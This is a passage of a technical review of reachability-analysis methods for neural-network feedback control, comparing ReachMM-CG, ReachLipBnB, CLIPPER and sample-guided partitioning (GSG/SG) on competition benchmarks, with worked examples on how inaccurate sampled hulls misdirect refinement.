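ReachMM-CG builds on ReachMM, a method for nonlinear systems in continuous time introduced in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023). A box around n state variables has 2n sides. ReachMM sets up an equation for how fast each side moves, which gives an "embedding system" with 2n variables. Simulating this system once gives a sound box for every moment of the run.

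ReachMM needs only the states on a side of the box to find how fast that side moves. For the upper limit on position, it fixes the position at that limit and lets the other variables range over the box. CROWN's linear functions then give the range of controls for those states. This preserves part of the link between state and control. For linear systems, a variant substitutes the linear functions into the dynamics, as Reach-LP does, and returns the same boxes as Reach-LP if the time step is small enough.

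CROWN usually takes most of the computing time, so ReachMM runs it only on fairly large cells. It then splits each one into subcells and moves every subcell forward using the large cell's linear functions. This is sound because functions that bound the network over a whole cell also bound it over each part of that cell.

However, using subcells doesn't tighten the bounding functions they share. In the one-dimensional loop with the two-ReLU controller, CROWN on [−1, 1] bounds x′ between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. These lines are 0.5 apart, so even a subcell containing a single state gets a bound 0.5 wide. Running CROWN separately on the whole cell from 0.5 to 1 gives the exact bound, 0.25 to 0.5.

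Jafarpour and colleagues describe an algorithm that merges all the boxes into one after every step and cuts that box into a new uniform grid. The later paper describes ReachMM as splitting only the initial set, which avoids the over-approximation that merging adds.

### Splitting a box before it grows too wide

ReachMM-CG starts with the initial set as a single cell. In each control step, it does the following for every cell:

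- Run CROWN on the cell, or reuse the linear functions of a larger cell that contains it.
- Simulate the embedding system for a fraction γ of the control step, and divide the box's new width by its starting width. This gives a growth factor C.
- Predict the width at the end of the step as C^(1/γ) times the starting width.
- If the prediction exceeds the chosen limit ε, go back to the start of the step, cut the cell in half along every axis and repeat the procedure for each of the 2ⁿ pieces.
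- Otherwise, simulate the rest of the step and keep the resulting box as the cell for the next one.

For example, suppose γ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 and a box 0.16 wide grows by 3% in the first tenth of the step. The predicted width is 1.03¹⁰ × 0.16 = 0.215, so ReachMM-CG splits the box. A wrong prediction can't make the result unsound, and neither can GSG's samples.

Two settings limit computation in ReachMM-CG. The partition depth is the maximum number of times it can cut a cell, and the network depth is the deepest level of cells on which it runs CROWN. With two state variables, a partition depth of 6 allows up to 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. If the network depth is 2, at most 4² = 16 of the larger cells get their own CROWN bounds, and the smaller cells inside them reuse those bounds.

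Earlier forward methods such as GSG split only the initial set, so they propagate every cell through all the time steps. Splitting later reduces the number of cells in the early steps. To see the tradeoff in the one-dimensional loop, suppose the verifier bounds x and u separately, so each box grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, and the width limit is 1.

| Time step | Cells | Width of each box after the step | One-step runs, including rejected ones |
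|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.56 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.63 | 24 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.95 | 16 |

This takes 67 runs and gives a final bound of ±0.563. Starting with 16 cells takes 80 runs and gives ±0.504. The later cuts are less effective because they divide boxes that already contain unreachable states. But they use computation slightly more efficiently, since starting with 14 cells takes 70 runs and gives a looser bound of ±0.571.

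The width rule splits cells whether or not they affect the edge of the overall bound. In this loop all the boxes grow equally fast, so the rule splits all of them at once. For a one-step bound of ±0.501, it would need all 1,024 cells of the uniform grid, while GSG needs 39 calls. Cutting every axis at once also takes a lot of computation in higher dimensions.

### Three sources of error

Harapanahalli and colleagues based the algorithm on a theorem about how far a box can extend beyond a real trajectory. Let e(t) be the largest distance, along any axis, from the trajectory to a side of the box at time t. Then

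e(t) ≤ eᶜᵗ e(0) + ((eᶜᵗ − 1)/c) × (ℓᵤN + ℓ_wW)

Here c is the contraction rate of the embedding system. The boxes tend to shrink when c is negative and can grow when it is positive. N is the largest gap between the network's output and the verifier's bounds on it, and W is the largest gap between the actual disturbance and its limits. The factors ℓᵤ and ℓ_w measure how strongly the control and the disturbance affect the sides of the box.

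The formula separates three sources of error:

- The initial width of the cell, which expands or shrinks with eᶜᵗ. Any split reduces it.
- The looseness of the network bound. Only new CROWN runs on smaller cells reduce it.
- The disturbance. Splitting can't reduce W, although a smaller cell may have a lower c.

For example, let c = 1, t = 1.25, e(0) = 0.1, N = 0.02 and ℓᵤ = 1, with no disturbance. The initial width contributes 0.35 and the network bound 0.05, for a total of 0.40. Without another CROWN run, halving the cell reduces the total to 0.22 and halving it again reduces it to 0.14, but further halving cannot reduce it below the 0.05 from the network bound.

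The rate c describes the boxes rather than the system, so it can be positive even when every real trajectory settles down. It is also hard to compute. By a second theorem, c is at most the rate without the controller plus ℓᵤ times a bound on how fast the network's output can change. ReachMM-CG calculates neither c nor this upper limit and uses the measured growth factor instead.

The theorem assumes that the control changes continuously. In the experiments the controller acts only at fixed intervals, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of those results. It also doesn't show that cutting the fastest-growing boxes is the best use of a fixed budget.

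### Branching on how fast the output can change

The comparison also includes ReachLipBnB, a branch-and-bound method. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, find each side of the next box by minimising the next state in one direction. They first compute a Lipschitz constant L for the whole loop in that direction, which limits how much the result can change per unit of distance between starting states. This takes a semidefinite program, but only one constant is needed for all the cells in that search. The search works like the Moore-Skelboe algorithm and deletes any cell that can't contain the minimum. Its bounds come from L:

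- To bound a cell from below, run the loop from the cell's centre and subtract L times half the cell's diagonal from the result.
- In each round, cut up to 512 of the cells with the lowest lower bounds, along their longest sides.
- Stop when the lowest value found so far and the lowest lower bound differ by less than the tolerance.

In the one-dimensional loop x′ = 0.5x, suppose the Lipschitz bound is 0.6 instead of the exact 0.5, and the lowest simulated state is −0.48. The lower bound for [−1, 1] is −0.6. Cutting the interval in half gives lower bounds of −0.55 for the left half and −0.05 for the right. The search discards the right half because no state there can lead below −0.48. Each further round halves the remaining error and leaves only one cell to refine.

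ReachLipBnB also uses simulations. Its search starts with the lowest simulated value as an upper bound on the minimum. It applies principal component analysis to the simulated states to find the directions in which they spread out most, and it aligns the box with those directions to reduce the wrapping effect.

Entesari and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator over five steps. It took 0.989 seconds and about 1,100 branches with a tolerance of 0.1, and 1.518 seconds and about 8,800 branches with a tolerance of 0.001. The extra branches added only about half a second because bounding a cell takes just one run of the loop. A network trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant needed only 2,900 branches at the tighter tolerance.

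In the same test, Reach-LP with GSG took 0.89 seconds and Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds. The paper shows the resulting sets only in a figure, so these times alone don't establish which method was more efficient.

### Ten runs on the double integrator

Harapanahalli and colleagues ran five methods with two settings each. They used the initial set from the earlier Reach-LP example, which is 0.5 wide in both position and velocity. The table gives average times over 100 runs and the area of the final set after five steps. The middle columns are calculated from the settings.

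| Method | Setting | Boxes in the final set | Cells with their own CROWN bounds | Time (seconds) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | Width 0.1, depths 3 and 1 | Up to 64 | Up to 4 | 0.079 | 0.10 |
| ReachMM-CG | Width 0.05, depths 6 and 2 | Up to 4,096 | Up to 16 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM | Depths 2 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| ReachMM | Depths 6 and 2 | 4,096 | 16 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
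| Reach-LP, uniform | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| Reach-LP, uniform | 16 | 256 | 256 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, GSG | 55 calls | 28 | 28 | 0.913 | 0.53 |
| Reach-LP, GSG | 205 calls | 103 | 103 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | Tolerance 0.1 | 1 | None | 0.956 | 0.54 |
| ReachLipBnB | Tolerance 0.001 | 1 | None | 3.681 | 0.012 |

The uniform grid's settings of 4 and 16 are almost certainly the number of partitions per axis, although the paper describes them as the number of initial partitions. Going from 4 to 16 made the run 15 times longer, which fits an increase from 16 to 256 cells. In the 2021 experiments, Reach-LP with 16 cells took 0.263 seconds, close to the 0.212 seconds here. The area of 0.15 also matches ReachMM with 16 cells, as expected if the two methods return the same boxes.

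The paper's main claim is a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time, compared with "state-of-the-art partitioning algorithms". It doesn't name the competitor, but the numbers fit Reach-LP with the finer uniform grid. ReachMM-CG took 0.833 seconds and the grid took 3.149 seconds. The grid's area was 33% larger than ReachMM-CG's, which means ReachMM-CG's was 25% smaller. The comparison is therefore not with GSG, which did much worse than the grid.

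### Did GSG beat the grid at equal time?

GSG with 55 calls took over four times as long as the 16-cell grid and returned a set 3.5 times as large. The other runs took different amounts of time, so comparing them at equal times requires interpolation. Between the two grids, area was inversely proportional to time. At that rate, a uniform grid would reach an area of about 0.035 in 0.913 seconds and 0.015 in 2.164 seconds. GSG's areas at those times were about 15 and 6 times as large.

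The simulations explain only part of this. If GSG's calls took equally long in both runs, about 0.45 seconds of each run went to other work, presumably mostly simulations. Without this time, GSG's areas would still be about eight and five times the grid's.

This comparison mostly isolates the effect of the partitioner, because both partitioners use Reach-LP. However, the measure of area probably favours the grid, because the areas appear to be of the union of all the final boxes, while GSG is meant to tighten the single box around them.

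With the controller from the same Reach-LP example, the true set after five steps is a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.0006, while the smallest upright box around it has an area of 0.025, about 40 times as large. GSG doesn't shrink bounds that already fit inside the sampled box, whereas a uniform grid keeps shrinking all of them, so the union of its bounds can follow the parallelogram much more closely.

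This probably isn't the full explanation, especially for the shorter run. The area of 0.53 is about twice that of the initial set, so many of GSG's bounds probably still extended outside the sampled box. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't explain the result, and the only GSG setting they report is the number of calls. Measuring the area of the bounding box in the same runs would show whether GSG also did worse on its own objective.

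### What made ReachMM-CG faster

The other methods can't be compared as directly because they use different propagators and code. ReachMM and Reach-LP are the easiest pair. With 16 cells each, they returned the same area and ReachMM took 22% longer, so faster code doesn't explain ReachMM-CG's advantage over the grid.

Much of the advantage comes from sharing CROWN bounds. Increasing the number of boxes in ReachMM from 16 to 4,096 while computing CROWN bounds for the same 16 cells added 1.2 seconds, or about 0.0003 seconds per extra box. A box with its own CROWN bounds took about 0.016 seconds, over 50 times as long. With 4,096 boxes, ReachMM was already slightly tighter than the 256-cell grid and took less than half the time.

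Adding the width rule reduced the time by another 43% and the area by 17%. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of contraction guidance, because ReachMM and ReachMM-CG had the same depth limits.

GSG could also share CROWN bounds between cells. The published comparison changes the propagator, the freedom to share bounds and the freedom to split at later steps along with the splitting rule. A fair test of splitting by samples against splitting by contraction rate would keep the other three the same.

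ReachLipBnB's area is that of a single rotated box, while the other methods can fit many small boxes to the shape of the set, so its area of 0.012 is quite a good result. ReachLipBnB's other setting, a tolerance of 0.1, allows a large error on every side at every step for a set that starts only 0.5 wide.

### A nonlinear vehicle

Harapanahalli and colleagues also tested the width rule on a vehicle whose four state variables are its two position coordinates, heading and speed. A network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the vehicle towards the origin and around a circular obstacle, setting a new force and wheel angle every 0.25 seconds. The analysis covers 1.25 seconds. Each position coordinate starts within a range 0.2 wide, and the width limits apply only to these two coordinates.

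The table compares ReachMM-CG with ReachMM. The partition depth is always 2, which allows up to 256 cells. A network depth of 1 allows up to 16 cells with their own CROWN bounds, and a network depth of 2 allows up to 256. Volume here means the volume of the smallest box around the final set.

| Network depth | Splitting | Time (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All at the start (ReachMM) | 1.851 | 1.988 |
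| 1 | Width limit 0.2 | 1.583 | 1.689 |
| 1 | Width limit 0.25 | 1.243 | 1.846 |
| 2 | All at the start (ReachMM) | 4.274 | 0.803 |
| 2 | Width limit 0.2 | 3.332 | 0.787 |
| 2 | Width limit 0.25 | 2.636 | 0.986 |

Compared with making all the cuts at the start, the width rule with a limit of 0.2 took 14% less time at network depth 1 and 22% less at depth 2, and the volume was slightly smaller in both cases. With a limit of 0.25 at depth 2, it took 38% less time, but the volume was 23% larger.

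Extra CROWN runs had a much larger effect on accuracy. Without adaptive splitting, increasing the network depth from 1 to 2 reduced the volume by 60% but took 2.3 times as long. This fits the theorem, since splitting cells without rerunning CROWN does not tighten the network bound.

Later cuts could give a smaller volume on the vehicle than cutting everything at the start, even though they gave a looser bound in the one-dimensional example. One likely reason is that the bound on the network's output was exact in that example, while on the vehicle CROWN's looseness adds new width at every control step. Cuts to the initial set come too early to divide this added width. A later cut can divide it, so it expands less in the remaining steps.

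## The 2025 competition benchmarks: branch-and-bound that splits without samples

Akinwande and colleagues introduced CLIPPER in *Closing the Loop* and tested it on benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools. CLIPPER can split states along the trajectory, as ReachMM-CG does, as well as neurons inside the controller. It chooses these splits using the gradient of the bound being tightened, without simulations.

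CLIPPER is a branch-and-bound algorithm. It first computes a sound bound for the whole problem. If the bound doesn't prove the specification and CLIPPER finds no counterexample, it splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on both parts. The proof is complete when no unproved parts are left.

### One graph for the whole trajectory

CLIPPER first "unrolls" the loop by copying the controller and the dynamics for every time step and feeding each copy's output state into the next. The result is a single graph, similar to a very deep network, and CROWN-style linear bounds can propagate through all of it.

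These bounds need a linear function above and below every nonlinear operation, including those in the dynamics. In a model of a car, for example, one nonlinear term is the speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER bounds each term at the points of a grid, then fits one linear function above the upper values and one below the lower values. Splitting brings these two functions closer together. Any two lines that enclose x² between 0 and 2 are at least 1 apart in the middle. If CLIPPER cuts the range at 1, the lines for each half can be as little as 0.25 apart.

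CLIPPER can bound the graph in two ways:

- "Concrete" analysis puts a box around the state after every step, which discards the links between variables and between time steps.
- "Symbolic" analysis keeps linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances across all the steps.

In the earlier rotating-square example, concrete analysis suffers from the wrapping effect, while symbolic analysis gives an exact bound because the eight rotations cancel. CLIPPER uses concrete analysis by default and symbolic analysis at the steps where the safety check fails.

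### Choosing a split by its gradient

CLIPPER can make two types of split:

- It can cut the range of one state variable at one time step. At step zero this splits the initial set. At a later step, CLIPPER restarts the concrete analysis from each half, so the bounds on the controller and the dynamics become tighter from that step onwards.
- It can cut the range of values entering a neuron. If it cuts a ReLU's range at zero, the neuron is stable in both halves.

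To compare these options, CLIPPER runs a backward pass through the graph to compute the gradient of the bound at each possible split. It uses the size of each gradient to estimate how much that split would improve the bound. It then makes the split with the largest gradient, in the middle of the range or at the nearest grid point. Akinwande and colleagues call this heuristic MUNI.

GSG's excess measures how bad a cell's bound looks compared with the samples. It determines which cell to split next but not along which dimension. The gradient estimates what a particular split will achieve and is used to decide how to split a given cell. CLIPPER's pseudocode doesn't specify which cell to split next.

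The gradient is only a rough estimate of which cut will help most. In the earlier Reach-LP example on the double integrator, the upper limit on the next position was 0.9p + 0.6v + 0.05, where p is the position and v the velocity. The gradient is larger for p, so this rule would cut the position. But the limit is too high only because of the 0.05, which comes from the gap between CROWN's linear function and the real controller. A cut helps only if it shrinks that gap, so cutting the velocity would help more if the unstable neurons depend mainly on velocity.

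The excess, by contrast, doesn't show which variable to cut. If the samples include the worst starting state, though, the excess on this side is 0.05, which is the most that any splitting could gain there.

### Ten of 12 instances

The tests covered 12 instances from nine of the competition's 12 systems. Akinwande and colleagues converted the systems from continuous to discrete time with forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its current rate for the whole step.

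The comparison covered CLIPPER and five other tools, including CORA and immrax, an interval tool from the developers of ReachMM. To solve an instance, a tool had to prove the specification, except in four instances where sampling indicated that the specification fails. In those, it only had to compute a reachable set. The last three columns give the time in seconds, with a dash for an inconclusive result.

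| Instance | State variables | Specification fails in sampling | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | No | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 (cart on a spring) | 4 | No | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| TORA 2 | 4 | Yes | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| TORA 3 | 4 | Yes | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | No | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
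| Airplane | 12 | Yes | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | No | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | No | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | No | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | No | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved ten instances, CORA eight and immrax seven. The other three tools solved four each. CLIPPER's total includes six proofs, CORA's five and immrax's three.

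CORA was 3 to 14 times faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle and the two navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER describes that set with upright boxes and has to split more to compensate for the wrapping effect, while CORA uses shapes that can rotate with the set.

No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. However, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, list continuous-time proofs for the quadrotor by CORA in 30 seconds and by CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. The docking problem remained unsolved in the competition too, which they attribute to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance between the two spacecraft.

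### How the time step changed the benchmarks

Converting the systems to discrete time changed some of the verification results. All five tools in the 2025 competition proved that the cart in TORA 2 and TORA 3 reaches its goal, but the discrete versions fail.

The cart is attached to a spring, and a rotating weight can push it only weakly. Without these pushes, the spring keeps √(p² + v²) constant, but a forward Euler step of half a second multiplies it by 1.118. This quantity starts at about 0.88 and is less than 0.93 everywhere in the goal region. After one step the cart is still far from the goal. After two steps the quantity is at least 0.97 and keeps growing, so no controller could reach the goal.

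The published definition of TORA 1 has a more serious problem, because no controller can meet its specification from any starting state. The definition uses one-second steps and requires the position to stay between −2 and 2. The position after three steps is −2p + 2v, plus or minus at most 0.3, where p and v are now the starting values. Since p is between 0.6 and 0.7 and v is between −0.7 and −0.6, the position is then −2.1 or lower. Yet five tools reportedly proved the specification, and the sampling found no violation, so the experiments probably used a smaller time step than the printed one.

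### Splitting later states or only the initial set

Akinwande and colleagues also tested how much it helps to split states at later time steps. They ran CLIPPER on two systems until it had created 96 subproblems, once with all state splits allowed and once with splits of the initial set only.

| System | Allowed splits | Time (seconds) | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
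| Unicycle | Any time step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Any time step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Later splits made the final volume 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control. In both cases, the sides of the box are about 8% shorter on average. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively, so the advantage would probably be smaller at equal running time.

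The attitude control runs took more than 2,000 seconds, although CLIPPER had proved the specification for that system in 3.5 seconds. As with the robot arm, proving a specification can require far less splitting than computing a tight bound.

Both versions use the gradient to choose splits, so this test doesn't show whether the gradient is a good way to choose them. The paper doesn't compare the gradient rule with a simpler one, such as cutting the widest side, or with one based on samples, and its baselines don't include GSG.

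CLIPPER did not split a neuron on any of the 12 instances. The controllers are small, and most of the slack comes from the linear bounds on the dynamics. On Unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first concrete pass.

### Hand-set grids in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Most of the splitting in the 2025 competition was much simpler. For many of the harder problems, the developers chose a fixed grid for each benchmark in advance. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe these examples:

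| Tool | Benchmark | Splitting of the initial set |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Navigation, standard controller | Recursive |
| CROWN-Reach | Quadrotor | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 (1,024 boxes) |
| CROWN-Reach | Navigation, standard controller | 40 × 16 × 1 × 1 (640 boxes) |
| immrax | Navigation, robust controller | 15 × 15 × 1 × 1 (225 boxes) |
| JuliaReach | TORA, first controller | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 (240 boxes) |
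| NNV | Single pendulum | 35 × 40 (1,400 boxes) |

Many of the grids have more cuts along some axes than others. The quadrotor grid divides each position coordinate into eight intervals and leaves two of the velocities whole. Dividing all six uncertain variables into eight would give 262,144 boxes instead of 1,024. The developers choose by hand which dimensions to split, while CLIPPER uses gradients. CLIPPER's tests weren't fully automatic either, since it used a preset split of the heading into two cells on Unicycle.

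Changing the controller can reduce the need for splitting even more. The navigation benchmark has a standard controller and a "robust" one trained on sets of states instead of single points. For the robust controller, CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes instead of 640, and CORA took 2 seconds instead of 423.

Little had changed by July 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition with the same 12 benchmarks and four of the five tools, without NNV. The grids were the same, the tools proved and disproved essentially the same instances, and docking was still unsolved. JuliaReach's developers made the largest improvement by rewriting some of its libraries, which cut the time for TORA's first controller from 232 to 66 seconds with the same 240 boxes.

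### Where recent methods use simulations

CLIPPER's tests used sampling only to check which specifications fail. Akinwande and colleagues turned off sampling in CORA and CROWN-Reach because a simulated violation could end a run before the tool computed a reachable set. In the competition, CORA usually starts with random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA confirms the violation with reachability analysis; otherwise, it attempts a proof. The simulations don't influence how CORA splits the initial set.

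The method that Geng and colleagues published in December 2025 does use simulated trajectories to choose splits. It uses them to rank the cells and to help separate those that contain both satisfying and violating states from those whose bounds are merely too loose. Cells of the first kind have to be split, however tight their bounds are. GSG's excess can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because the bounds can extend far beyond the samples in both.

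Simulations can also be used to find a candidate answer for a verifier to check. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* describes an algorithm that looks for a box of states guaranteed to reach a target. It samples a larger box, keeps the states whose simulations reach the target, and draws a smaller box around them. It then checks the smaller box with a sound analysis and, if the check fails, samples again inside that box. The algorithm uses samples to choose which region to test, but it does not keep a list of cells to split.

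Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), whose work Akinwande and colleagues build on, used simulations to decide which cells of a fixed grid to skip. They studied a car whose emergency brake relies on a camera, divided its possible distances and speeds into a 100 × 100 grid, and ran 5,000 simulations per cell. They discarded the cells in which a simulation failed and tried to prove the rest safe, but 3,868 cells remained undecided.

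Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these without further simulations, partly with an argument about braking distances that doesn't require analyzing the network. They expect the other 2,752 to require neuron splits, but their gradient rule didn't choose any on this system either.

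## Small constructed examples: how a sampled hull misdirects refinement

GSG reduced the error on most of the random networks but did much worse than a uniform grid on the double integrator. The published experiments only estimate the true reachable sets, so they can't show how much inaccurate samples contributed to these results. We know the true sets in the small examples below and can calculate how an inaccurate sampled hull affects the splitting and what would fix it. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

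The excess of a bound has two parts:

excess = slack + shortfall

The slack is the distance from the true edge of the reachable set to the bound, and splitting can remove it. The shortfall is the distance from the outermost sample to the true edge, which splitting can't remove because a sound bound always reaches at least as far as the true edge. GSG ranks cells by the sum of the two, although only the slack is a reason to split a cell.

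### For a single bound, samples don't change the order

Suppose we only want an upper limit on one output, and three cells have upper bounds of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1. If the highest sample is 1.0, the bounds exceed it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the highest sample is 0.7, they exceed it by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The cells rank in the same order in both cases because GSG subtracts the same number from every bound.

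In this case GSG is an ordinary best-first search that makes the same splits as the Moore-Skelboe algorithm, which uses no samples. The samples only affect when the search stops, and the search can stop before the budget runs out only if a sample reaches the true maximum exactly. With a budget of 100 propagator calls, GSG returns the same bound with ten simulations as with a million, so anyone who needs a single limit could skip the simulations.

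### With several bounds, one missed extreme can block the rest

When GSG has to tighten several limits at once, it compares excesses measured from different samples. Suppose there are two cells, where cell A determines the upper limit on x₁ and cell B determines the upper limit on x₂.

| | x₁ (cell A) | x₂ (cell B) |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Highest sample | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Bound | 1.52 | 1.3 |
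| Excess | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Slack | 0.02 | 0.40 |

GSG splits A because A has the larger excess, although splitting it gains almost nothing. One piece of A always contains the state that leads to 1.5, however often GSG splits A. That piece has an excess of at least 0.50, which is more than B's 0.40, so GSG never splits B.

If both lower limits are exactly zero, the error starts at 0.46. Splitting A can't bring it below 0.44, even with a million calls, whereas splitting only B could reduce it to 0.013.

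The problem comes from *unequal* shortfalls. If the samples for x₂ had also fallen short by 0.5, B's excess would have been 0.90 and GSG would have split B first, as it should. In general, GSG can leave a side with slack as large as the largest shortfall minus that side's own shortfall.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the one-dimensional loop x′ = x − 0.5x, with x starting between −1 and 1. Suppose the samples reach the true upper edge at 0.5 but stop at −0.49 on the lower side. The excess on the lower side then never falls below 0.01. GSG stops refining the upper side once the excess there is smaller than 0.01, so the upper bound stays at 0.508.

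This might help explain why GSG did worse than SG on the (2, 100, 2) networks, but the published results don't include the shortfalls.

There are several ways to fix it:

- **Update the hull during the search.** In the GSG algorithm that Everett and colleagues published, the hull never changes after the initial simulations. GSG could instead run one more simulation from the middle of each cell it splits. As it keeps splitting the part of A that leads to 1.5, these simulations get closer to the true maximum. Once one of them exceeds 1.12, A's excess is below 0.40 and GSG moves on to B. With IBP, one simulation per split adds only about a quarter to the arithmetic. ReachLipBnB already runs the loop from the centre of every cell.
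- **Rank cells by measured improvement.** Splitting A lowers its bound by at most 0.02. If splitting B halves its slack, its bound falls by 0.20. A partitioner that tried each cell once and then favoured the larger gain would quickly settle on B.
- **Set a minimum cell size.** GSG would then set aside the piece of A that leads to 1.5 once it became small enough. But before turning to B, it would have to do the same with every other piece of A whose excess is above 0.40.

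The improvement measured after a split can also mislead. One split may not tighten the bound at all even though the next would tighten it a lot, and with CROWN a smaller cell can have a looser bound. The partitioner should measure the change in the cell's own bound rather than in the overall bound, because if two cells stick out equally far on the same side, the overall bound doesn't move until both have been split. CLIPPER avoids trial splits by using gradients to estimate the improvement beforehand, but these estimates can be wrong.

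### SG splits everything the samples missed

SG splits every cell that sticks out of the hull, so it splits more cells on every side where the hull falls short.

In the one-dimensional loop, suppose the sampled hull is ±0.49 instead of ±0.5, a gap that about 100 random simulations typically leave. Every starting state above 0.98 or below −0.98 now leads outside the hull, so no cell containing such a state can fit inside it, however small the cell. When the cells are 1/512 wide, 12 at each end still fail to fit, compared with one at each end for an exact hull. At a width of 1/2048, 42 at each end fail to fit, again compared with one.

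The table shows the total number of propagator calls. For the updated hull, SG takes the oldest cell first and runs a simulation from the middle of every new cell. Within each row of the table, all methods return the same bound.

| Tolerance | Bound | Exact hull | Hull 0.01 short | Hull 0.01 short, then updated | Uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | ±0.5010 | 39 | 103 | 71 | 1,024 |
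| 1/2048 | ±0.5002 | 47 | 239 | 87 | 4,096 |

Even with the short hull, SG needs far fewer calls than the grid. But the extra work grows quickly as the tolerance falls, because SG splits the 2% of the initial set that the samples missed into a uniform grid. Updating the hull prevents this, since the simulations get closer to the edge as the cells get smaller.

GSG avoids the problem in this example without any updates. The outermost cell always has a larger excess than its neighbours, so GSG does not split the neighbours and still reaches ±0.501 in 39 calls. A hull that is equally short on both sides therefore wastes calls in SG but not in GSG. However, a hull that is short on only one side can stop GSG from refining the other side.

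### Why six state variables are much harder to sample than two

With one state variable, running more simulations easily fixes a hull that is too short. Ten thousand simulations would reduce the average shortfall in this loop from 0.01 to about 0.0001. With more variables, the shortfall shrinks much more slowly.

Suppose an output is the sum of n state variables, each of which starts anywhere between 0 and 1. The output ranges from 0 to n and reaches its maximum only when every variable is at 1. For a small distance s, a random start has a chance of sⁿ/n! of landing within s of the maximum. With N random starts, the expected number that land this close is N sⁿ/n!, which equals one when

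s = (n!/N)^(1/n)

For 1,000 samples, this formula gives a shortfall of 2.2% of the range with two variables and 16% with six. The exact averages are slightly lower, about 2% and 15%. The table also shows the average shortfall when all 1,000 samples are on the surface of the box.

| State variables | Shortfall, starts anywhere in the box | Shortfall, starts on the surface | Starts needed anywhere in the box for a 2% shortfall | Corners of the box |
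|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 5.1% | 400,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 14.6% | 11.5% | 150 million | 64 |

The samples fall short at both ends of the range. With six variables, 1,000 samples therefore cover only about 71% of its true width.

The part of the initial set that leads beyond the samples is still tiny. On average, a new random sample has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the highest of N earlier ones, whatever the number of variables. After 1,000 samples, only about 0.1% of the initial set leads past any given side of the hull. But in six dimensions, a box with 0.1% of the volume is 32% as wide as the initial set along every axis, so the states in such a region can lead far outside the hull.

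Sampling the surface of the input set is very effective in two dimensions but helps only a little in six. It can also fail completely. For the absolute-value network, the surface is just the points −1 and 1, which both give an output of 1. The sampled hull would therefore be a single point and miss the minimum, which comes from an input in the middle. Taking some samples from the surface and some from the interior is safer.

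Simulating the corners gives an exact hull whenever the output is a linear function of the starting state, and 64 simulations take little compute. In a neural feedback loop, the extreme may not be at a corner. An algorithm can then start from the most extreme sample so far and follow the gradient of the output, moving the starting state in small steps that push the output further out. For the sum, this leads to the correct corner from any starting point. With a neural network, it may end at a local maximum, so it should start from several samples.

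### How fast sampled hulls converge

Research on estimating reachable sets from samples alone supports these calculations. Lew and Pavone (2020) proved in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* that the convex hull of the samples converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity, provided each simulation has some chance of ending near any given reachable state. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so we can't use it to calculate the shortfall after 1,000 simulations. They also proposed "adversarial" sampling, which uses gradients to speed up convergence.

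Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, added a rate. Let L limit how much the loop can stretch the distance between two starting states. To get within ε of the true convex hull, it is enough to have a sample within ε/L of every point on the surface of the initial set. The theorem covers the surface with D balls of radius ε/2L. If each of M samples has at least a probability Λ of landing within ε/2L of any given surface point, the chance of failure is at most

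D(1 − Λ)^M

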